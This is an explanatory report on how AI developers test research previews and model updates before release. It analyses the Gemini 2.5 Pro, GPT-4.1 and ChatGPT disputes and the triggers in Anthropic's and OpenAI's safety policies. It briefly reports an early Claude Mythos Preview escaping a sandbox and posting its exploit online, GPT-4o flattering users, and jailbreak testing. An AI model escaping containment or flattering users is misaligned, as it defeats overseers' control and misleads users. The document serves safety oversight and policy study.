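# Safety testing before release for AI research previews and for updates to models already in use

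## What counts as a research preview, an update and detailed safety testing?

Safety testing before release is the work an AI developer does to learn what a model could do wrong, or help someone else do wrong, before people outside the company can use it. Large developers usually do a lot of this testing for a new flagship model and report the tests and results in a public document called a system card. Many releases are smaller. A developer may release a model as a "research preview" or an "experimental" version, or change a model that millions of people already use and keep its name. Some of these releases have had less testing than a flagship, and others have had tests that the developer didn't describe publicly. Whether anyone should require detailed testing for them depends partly on what terms like "research preview" and "update" mean, and companies use these terms loosely.

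### How a model reaches the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. In pre-training, the main training run, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. In post-training, developers shape the base model's behaviour and skills by training it further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

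During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so there is no single moment when "the model" comes into being, and several checkpoints can have the same product name. The developer also has to build a product around the model: a chat window, web access, filters for harmful content, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. For example, ChatGPT is the system through which people use the model GPT-5.

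A model's first users are generally the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes three stages: research, where the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, where it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely; and external deployment. Internal use also carries risks. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox during internal use and posted details of its exploit on public websites.

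A developer can give limited access to a model between internal use and general release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended small-scale or reversible deployment before anything large or irreversible, so that a developer can notice harm while it is still small. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over several months, but the practice did not catch on. Developers came to rely on testing and safeguards followed by a broad launch. Limited access returned in 2026 with Mythos Preview and then with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google at first withheld Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

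### A label that the developer chooses

A research preview is a release that its developer labels as provisional, using a word such as "preview", "experimental" or "beta". The label doesn't determine how many people can use the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access only for organisations on an allow-list. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the initial number of partners as roughly 50, with about 150 more to follow in June. By contrast, Google's *Experimental models*, a 2024 page for software developers, described such models as both "not for production use" and "available for all users". Google still used this wording in March 2025, shortly before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model. The risk of misuse is very different when anyone with an account can use a model than when only a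 few dozen known organisations can.

Google has also changed what it means by "preview". On the older page, experimental models were a kind of preview, and previews were not to be used in production. Google later told 9to5Google (2025) that the Gemini 2.5 models' changes from the experimental label to the preview label were "just name changes". In the naming scheme Google has described since September 2025, a preview "may be used for production" and only the "experimental" label comes with a warning. Some models never lose the preview label. Google's 2026 list shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview as already shut off and includes no stable version of it.

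Google's definitions cover billing, rate limits, and how much notice customers get before Google withdraws a model, but they don't mention safety tests. The preview label is best read as a description of support and stability. It doesn't indicate how risky a model is or how well the developer tested it.

### What changes in an update

An update is a changed version of a model already in use. Here too, what the developer changed is a more useful guide than the name. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allows for many versions of the same model, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that activate on risky tasks, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations.

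The quickest part of a model's setup to change is the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's conversation begins. Changing it requires no training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released a new system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce a fault in GPT-4o, a model then in ChatGPT. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, a slower change that took around 24 hours.

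New post-training changes a model's weights. OpenAI calls its regular updates of this kind "mainline updates". It made five major ones to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year, without changing the name users see. Its staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate that model.

New tools can give a system access to the web, a user's files or a machine for running code without changing the model's weights. The UK government listed tool access, along with fine-tuning, as a change that could warrant a new risk assessment. Using more computation per answer doesn't change the weights either. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they reply, and more steps can let them solve harder problems. Anthropic reports its benchmark scores at a stated "effort" setting, mostly the highest available, because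 the same model's performance depends on how long it works.

Most people would say that a new base model, from a fresh pre-training run, is a new model rather than an update. Smaller changes can also be significant, because ordinary updates use the same methods that have recently driven progress at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

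Users may not notice when a model changes. 9to5Google observed that the Gemini app gave no sign when Google changed 2.5 Pro in May 2025. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle. Programmers who use Google's "latest" alias get the most recently released version, which can be experimental. Google emails them two weeks before it switches the version.

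### What testers look for

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit a software flaw or help someone fix a failed step in making a biological weapon. A propensity test examines what the model tends to do, such as mislead or flatter the user or ignore a restriction, including when nobody has asked for harm. In a safeguard test, testers attack the refusals, filters and monitoring the developer has put around the model. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the refusals.

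OpenAI's current reports contain all of these. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on safeguards and on capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October 2026 update, has chapters on jailbreaks, obeying restrictions, and not deceiving users.

Results from one kind of test cannot replace results from another. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score badly on a test of biological knowledge, even if it knows a lot. The EU Code therefore calls for evaluators to have, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. A high refusal rate can also be misleading. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports an Anthropic paper of November 2026 which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates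 can miss what happens as a conversation develops. A user may reframe a request several times before the model complies.

Companies do most of the testing internally. In 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it tested an update to ChatGPT. Automated tests measured the model's skill and personality, and experienced staff talked with it in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. A small share of users then received the new version so that the company could compare their reactions. The checks on whether a model could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons applied to "potentially frontier models", which might not include an ordinary update.

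### What makes testing detailed

A model's failure at a dangerous task proves little unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, covers better prompts, more tools, more computation and extra training on the task, and aims to bring out what a determined user could get. The EU Code's standard is elicitation that matches the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools the model will have in real use.

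The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the reported methods of eight developers with that standard. One reported method is "pass@5" scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The single-attempt score of 20% therefore understates what an attacker who can retry could achieve with the model.

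The Code describes 20 business days as suitable for this kind of testing for most risks and methods. Testers have to design tasks, run them, and read through the results, partly to catch software bugs or unexpected refusals that can make a model look less able than it is.

Outside testers add expertise and can check the developer's claims, provided they get real access. The UK government wanted them to have enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions without safeguards, and all the components of the finished system where possible. It also noted that letting outsiders download a model to their own machines raises the chance of theft or a leak.

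Finally, the tests should be on the version the developer releases, with the same weights, tools and instructions. If the tested version differs, the developer needs an argument that the differences do not matter.

### Untested, rushed, out of date or unpublished

When critics say that a company released a model "without safety testing", they may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

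In the plainest case, the developer never ran the test on this release, but it still helps to ask which test was missing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation of April 2025, reports that OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, some of them on fine-tuned models, but had done them only on older and less capable models. The safety report for its o3-mini model gave a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but not of any newer model. It would be wrong to call o3-mini "untested", because it had a safety report and lacked only one demanding test.

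A separate complaint is that testing was shortened. According to the same investigation, testers had six months for GPT-4 and days for the later o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter. Both accounts repeat one newspaper story, so they count as a single piece of evidence. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI cited automation. He may have been right about tests that a computer can run overnight, but it is harder to see how automation alone would shorten work that needs outside experts or new datasets.

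A developer may also test a checkpoint, continue training, and release the result. A former technical employee called this bad practice. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Both could be true. Whether the tests still apply depends on what the later training changed, which outsiders can rarely see. Updates raise the same problem on a larger scale, because an update is also a tested model with later changes.

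Finally, the developer may have run the tests but not published them. In 2025 OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches", while its safety evaluations also covered smaller updates. A missing card therefore did not prove that OpenAI had skipped the tests, although outsiders could not tell whether it had. Publication lets other people find mistakes and puts some pressure on the developer to test properly, but it does not make a weak test stronger.

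Publication can also be partial. Under the EU Code, a regulator receives the full report and the public receives at most a summary. The UK government warned that a detailed description of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could itself cause harm. The blogger thezvi points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model has a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. Anyone who opened only the card would have badly underestimated how much Google had reported, but he often found scores in the longer report with no way to tell what they meant.

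## Which models were released with lighter testing or reporting, and why?

Critics of light testing most often cite three releases: OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The reason was different each time. OpenAI's directors described ChatGPT as a research project on an old model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning it was not among the most capable models of its day. Outsiders can show that safety documents for the two 2025 models were published late or not at all, but it is harder to establish whether the developers also left out tests.

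### ChatGPT as a research project

The best-known official defence of the ChatGPT release came eighteen months later, in a dispute over the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board on his return. In May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that they stood by the dismissal, and Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist. Kachwala, in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported their reply for Reuters as mainly a defence of Altman's conduct. On ChatGPT, they wrote that OpenAI had released it to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that GPT-3.5, its underlying model, had already been available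 for more than eight months.

Only the eight months of earlier access in this defence bear on safety. If GPT-3.5 could help a malicious user, it could have done so since the spring. But the earlier access was mainly for programmers, whereas ChatGPT gave the model to anyone with a web browser, in a form that invites people to talk about their own lives. The lack of trouble among programmers is therefore weaker evidence about how safe the model would be for the general public.

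It is unclear which of the four failures, if any, ChatGPT shows. Toner complained about oversight, while Taylor and Summers defended the launch by citing the product's purpose and the age of its model. Their statements don't show what OpenAI tested before the launch. The industry began pledging to publish safety reports in July 2023, so OpenAI broke no such promise in 2022.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment

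Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no account of safety tests that day. Within days it opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. It explained on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model to more people quickly.

When journalists asked where the model card was, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune on 2 April that the company had carried out "assurance evaluations" and other tests before the release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental. She said that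 Google uses such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it would publish a card, with the results of tests it had already run, when the production version launched.

Doshi's explanation is partly sensible, because if Google expected to change the model before production, a card written in March would soon describe a version that nobody used. But the people who most need the results are those using the version already available, and by 3 April that could be anyone with a free account. If Google had already finished the tests, it could easily have published the results with a note that the model might change.

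Google had also promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing. Nolan and Kahn judged that this promise almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was advertising the model as the leader on benchmarks, which made it hard to argue otherwise. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, had taken part in the assessment.

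Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. By then it was calling the model a "preview", though *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, describes it as essentially the same model that Google had released. The card had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations he offered. Google might have released its most powerful model before it finished testing, and might still be testing, or it might have a new policy of holding results back until the model reached all Google users.

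Google said that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate" and that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried about what that phrase might exclude. A version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model, but under a once-per-family rule it might never get its own report.

On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with results for specific evaluations, which users had waited 34 days to see. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June. It is only a suspicion that Google also did the testing late. A month seems long for writing up finished work, but large companies are often slow to approve documents. The main evidence against late testing is Google's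 statement of 2 April.

The dispute resumed in August, when 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI UK, which organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now lists 63 signatories, including some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever its developer calls it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say who outside the company was testing each model and when.

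Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the company said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 only after releasing it on 25 March. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its other outside testers.

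Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on the commitment. Companies promised to consider outside evaluations before deployment "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of room, and even PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that clause. The promise to explain how governments take part is much firmer. Fortune asked Google about this in April, and the answer came at the end of August. Google's statement was also easy to misread, because readers told that a government institute checks models "as part of our development process" will probably assume the check happens before launch.

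Other companies also published safety reports late or kept them short in the same months. OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research in February 2025 and said it had tested it rigorously, but didn't publish its safety report until 22 days later. Meta's card for Llama 4, in April, was about as short as Google's first one. At the end of August, TIME reported that xAI had yet to release a safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July. Some of these releases were neither previews nor minor updates, so provisional labels can't fully explain the late or short reports. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. That is one expert's impression, though Google's hurry to reach more users is consistent with it.

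### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, who said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would get no separate card. Google, by contrast, had promised to publish its own report later.

Some programmers could use GPT-4.1 before its launch. Software blogger Simon Willison notes that a model codenamed Quasar had been available for two weeks on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. He adds that OpenAI let slip at the launch that Quasar was GPT-4.1. Users of an anonymous preview have even less information than users of a model labelled "experimental", because they don't know whose safety policy applies.

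Whether GPT-4.1 counts as a "frontier" model depends largely on which models it is compared with. OpenAI pointed to its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan compared it with GPT-4o, whose safety tests had shown some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would hold back a release. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, reporting in its announcement that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites 80% of the time. Kahn and Nolan concluded that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had stayed under.

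OpenAI's comparison is somewhat persuasive about capability. If o3 is better at every dangerous task and OpenAI has tested it thoroughly, o3's results set an upper limit on what GPT-4.1 can do. But o3 and its safety report came out on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so no outsider could check that limit at launch. Benchmark rankings also don't measure propensities or safeguards. An encyclopedia entry, *GPT 4.1*, mentions two research teams that independently found signs of worse misalignment than in GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, liked the small version of the model but wrote that he hated the precedent.

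A month later OpenAI gave a fuller answer. On 14 May it brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini to both paying and free users (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*). Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the safety considerations for GPT-4.1 were substantial but different from those for a frontier model, according to a summary of the TechCrunch report. OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for its internal test results, and promised to publish such results more often. Heidecke's answer seems more reasonable than the spokesperson's because it allows for a shorter or different report on a model behind the frontier, but it doesn't justify having had no report for the first month.

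GPT-4.1 is therefore one of the models released without a published safety report, and it may also be one of those released without testing. OpenAI never said that it had skipped tests, but it might have done so because it considered GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". The Financial Times report of shortened testing doesn't settle whether OpenAI skipped tests on GPT-4.1, because its example was o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models. If the newspaper's sources were right, OpenAI also rushed testing for major releases, which a rule aimed only at previews and updates wouldn't cover.

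### Previews and updates with more documentation

A research preview or a small update can still come with a safety report, as OpenAI's own releases show. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025, a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published a full system card. It wrote an addendum to the GPT-5 card for GPT-5.1, a November 2025 update. It also used its *Model Release Notes* to record a January 2026 change to the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, which was meant to make the model's personality more conversational. An addendum would have suited GPT-4.1 well, because OpenAI could have reported the few results Heidecke thought relevant and referred readers to the GPT-4o card for the rest.

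Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) heavily and withheld it from general release, the opposite of what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also called a "preview" at some point. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos could identify thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser and write working exploits for them without human guidance. Some runs cost under $50. Anthropic learned this while it could still decide who would have access. If it had released the model to everyone as an experiment and tested it afterwards, some attackers might have found out at the same time.

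Google seems to have changed its practice since the row over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* had 28 entries for Gemini models in November 2026, 16 of them dated that year. Versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of the small Flash model each have a card, dated between 19 May and 2 September. Gemini 3 Pro, which never lost its preview label, also has one. The date on each card is when it was last changed, so users may or may not have had the card on the day of release.

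According to a footnote to the list, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". The model has no card and no entry in the list. This fits the policy Doshi described. If the card comes with the production version, a model that never reaches production gets no card, however many people have used it.

### Reports that lean on an earlier model

By 2026 it had become hard to tell flagship models from updates. The Future of Life Institute's index compares the flagship models of nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June. These include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1. All four look like updates from their version numbers, but a version number doesn't show whether the developer trained a new base model.

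Some of these releases had detailed tests. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get the model's help with known weapons. It also tested versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and several tests with PhD-level scientists' scores as a baseline. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and a US government centre also carried out outside evaluations. Both companies released the version that had gone through the final round of safety tests. In addition to running new tests, they compared each model with another one. OpenAI measured GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 in biochemistry knowledge, and Anthropic noted that Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview in designing biological sequences.

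Gemini 3.1 Pro is a more doubtful case. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google changed the model after the final round of safety evaluations, though it described the changes in its documentation. For the biological and chemical tests, the institute's index cites one page of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and four pages of the safety report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. It lists tests such as expert red-teaming and preliminary results from a laboratory trial, in which people attempt real laboratory work with a model's help, but doesn't separate the tests Google ran on the new model from those it carried over. A reader of the new card can't easily tell how much of the evidence is about the new model either. It would be understandable if Google didn't repeat the laboratory trial, since such trials are slow and expensive and the two models' cards are dated three months apart. Of the four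 failures, the risk here is out-of-date testing, which Google reduced by disclosing the changes.

Meta, by contrast, moved from a short card for Llama 4 in 2025 to a report on Muse Spark that devotes 19 pages to chemical and biological risk. Meta concluded that the model reached its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, because the company couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. It also concluded that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". These are Meta's own judgements, but the report lets outsiders see where Meta relies on safeguards to reduce risk.

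xAI published a card for Grok 4.1, but it didn't assign the model a risk level, and the index found no data on whether the model could automate AI research. The card does correct an error in xAI's earlier reporting, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out.

Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek has published the least about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) found nothing on safety evaluations in the 22-page technical report for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Programmers who requested "deepseek-chat" got ten successive releases under that name over nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. DeepSeek listed the changes in its release notes, but its public documents don't show whether it repeated any safety tests. The institute's 2026 index gives DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai an F for risk assessment.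 According to the index, however, Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones and work under binding national rules, which include security assessments before release. Their poor public reporting is therefore weak evidence about what they test in private. This caveat doesn't apply to Mistral, a French company that also received an F.

### How common the gaps are

There seems to be no systematic count of releases without safety reports. Surveys of reporting practice mostly examine each company's leading model or overall documentation, so they can easily miss the releases of most interest here, such as a minor update or a preview that lasted two months.

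Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary access to the models. They were concerned about "silent updates", changes that materially affect what users get but are not publicly disclosed. Six developers documented substantial re-evaluation for major releases, and seven published numerical safety results. Eight kept public release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them, and most notes covered launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. DeepSeek and Mistral scored zero on all seven questions about safety evaluations.

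No developer in the survey made it possible for an outsider to match a published test to the model that users actually get. For example, programmers can request a version of GPT-5 with a date in its name, but OpenAI's card refers to "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" and doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had evaluated the final version of Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions. Reporting the highest score is cautious, though it makes those scores hard to trace to a particular version.

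These figures measure only disclosure. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked it against the evidence. Meta came last, with 8 points out of 37, partly because its developer service was hard to access during the study. The Future of Life Institute ranked Meta fourth of nine the same summer, mostly because it graded different things.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) tracked how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models once people use them. It found uneven progress at a time when developers increasingly share such information in private. Most AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, lack basic safety disclosures, according to a study described in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Many of the least transparent agents were web browsers with AI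 built in. Apart from the Chinese ones, almost all of the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an update that makes one of those models worse could also worsen hundreds of products made by other companies.

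## When do company safety policies call for new tests?

In 2025 Google and OpenAI largely decided for themselves which releases needed a safety report. A company's safety policy is supposed to limit that freedom, because it is a public promise about which tests and safeguards a model needs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI safety non-profit METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta and xAI.

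The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a basic design. Each company names abilities that would make a model very dangerous without extra protection, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each one. It then tests how close its models are to these thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. No company can run every test on every checkpoint, so each also needs a trigger, meaning a rule for when a changed model must be tested again.

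These three policies cover only very severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did, would probably not trigger new tests under any of them, however many people used it.

### Anthropic's rule before 2026

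Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 until the following February, set an unusually exact trigger for comprehensive testing. Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment of a new model or, where needed, an existing one, to determine whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to be comprehensively tested. A model met this standard if automated tests showed a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order comprehensive tests at their discretion. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

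Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as an amount of computation. Models tend to improve along a fairly regular trend as developers use more computation to train them. If a new model does as well as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, it has four times the effective compute, even if better algorithms produced part of the gain. Suppose that quadrupling the computation adds 10 points to a test score. A model that gains g points then has 4^(g/10) times the effective compute, so a gain of 5 points doubles it and a gain of 10 points quadruples it, which reaches the trigger.

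Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had tested comprehensively, which was not always the previous release, so a series of small updates could add up to require new tests. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.5, the total would be about 3.4 times the original after the third update and 5.1 times after the fourth, so the fourth would need comprehensive tests. If Anthropic had compared each update only with the one before, none of them would have needed those tests.

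Effective compute worked better for new base models than for updates. Anthropic defined it by the performance of a pretrained model and had no comparable measure of what later improvements add, so it counted months instead. Time is a crude substitute, because six months of post-training might bring one small adjustment or a large jump in reasoning, and Anthropic would have to test in either case.

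Anthropic doubled the original three-month interval in October 2024, saying it had made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admits that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Comprehensive testing was meant to remain valid for some time. Anthropic's staff tested versions of the model without safety training and informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. The company aimed to finish within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. If they chose to release it, they first had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body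 that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic also promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that one. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic explained that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

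### Risk Reports and single models

Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month and dropped both the fourfold rule and the six-month rule. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses periodic reports that cover many models and occasional analyses of a single model.

The periodic document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. It covers every model that is publicly deployed on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and some models that only staff can use. It has to include test results and safeguards for each model, and Anthropic's reasons for believing that the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, and says that Risk Reports, unlike system cards, won't come out with each new model.

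Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a model's catastrophic risks if it releases the model and finds it "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

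The policy gives no number for "significantly". Because it compares a model with all those previously analysed, Anthropic can update a weaker model to make it much better without triggering a separate analysis, as long as it remains less capable than a stronger model that has already been analysed. As with OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with o3, this is more reasonable for capabilities than for propensities.

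The reporting schedule leaves another gap. If Anthropic used the full 30 days and the full six months, a model released just after the date that one Risk Report covers might not be covered for almost seven months. A preview released and withdrawn before then might never be in a report. The policy has no special rule for previews and doesn't define "publicly deployed", so it is unclear whether access for approved organisations, as with Claude Mythos Preview, would count.

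There are good arguments for the new arrangement, though. Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is difficult if staff have to rush one out for every launch. The reports also cover powerful models that the company uses internally and may never release, which a trigger tied to public releases would miss.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the reports. In most cases, the board and the trust now learn of the decision afterward. But they must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' systems.

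In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle and writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Both points are right, but the old trigger did at least commit Anthropic to a definite test schedule while it was in force.

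### OpenAI's "plausible chance"

OpenAI's current framework is dated 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1 came out. It applies to any "new or updated deployment" with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. These reports describe the protections for such models. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area. The High threshold is for abilities that make known kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, and the Critical threshold is for abilities that create new kinds of severe harm.

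OpenAI's framework covers, for example, every frontier model that the company plans to release externally. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature, if they mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, and incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think that its capabilities have risen significantly.

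Once the framework covers a model, OpenAI has to run automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, before release. Each test has scores set in advance that indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model is below the threshold or has crossed it, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. It also decides whether the framework applies when this is unclear. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

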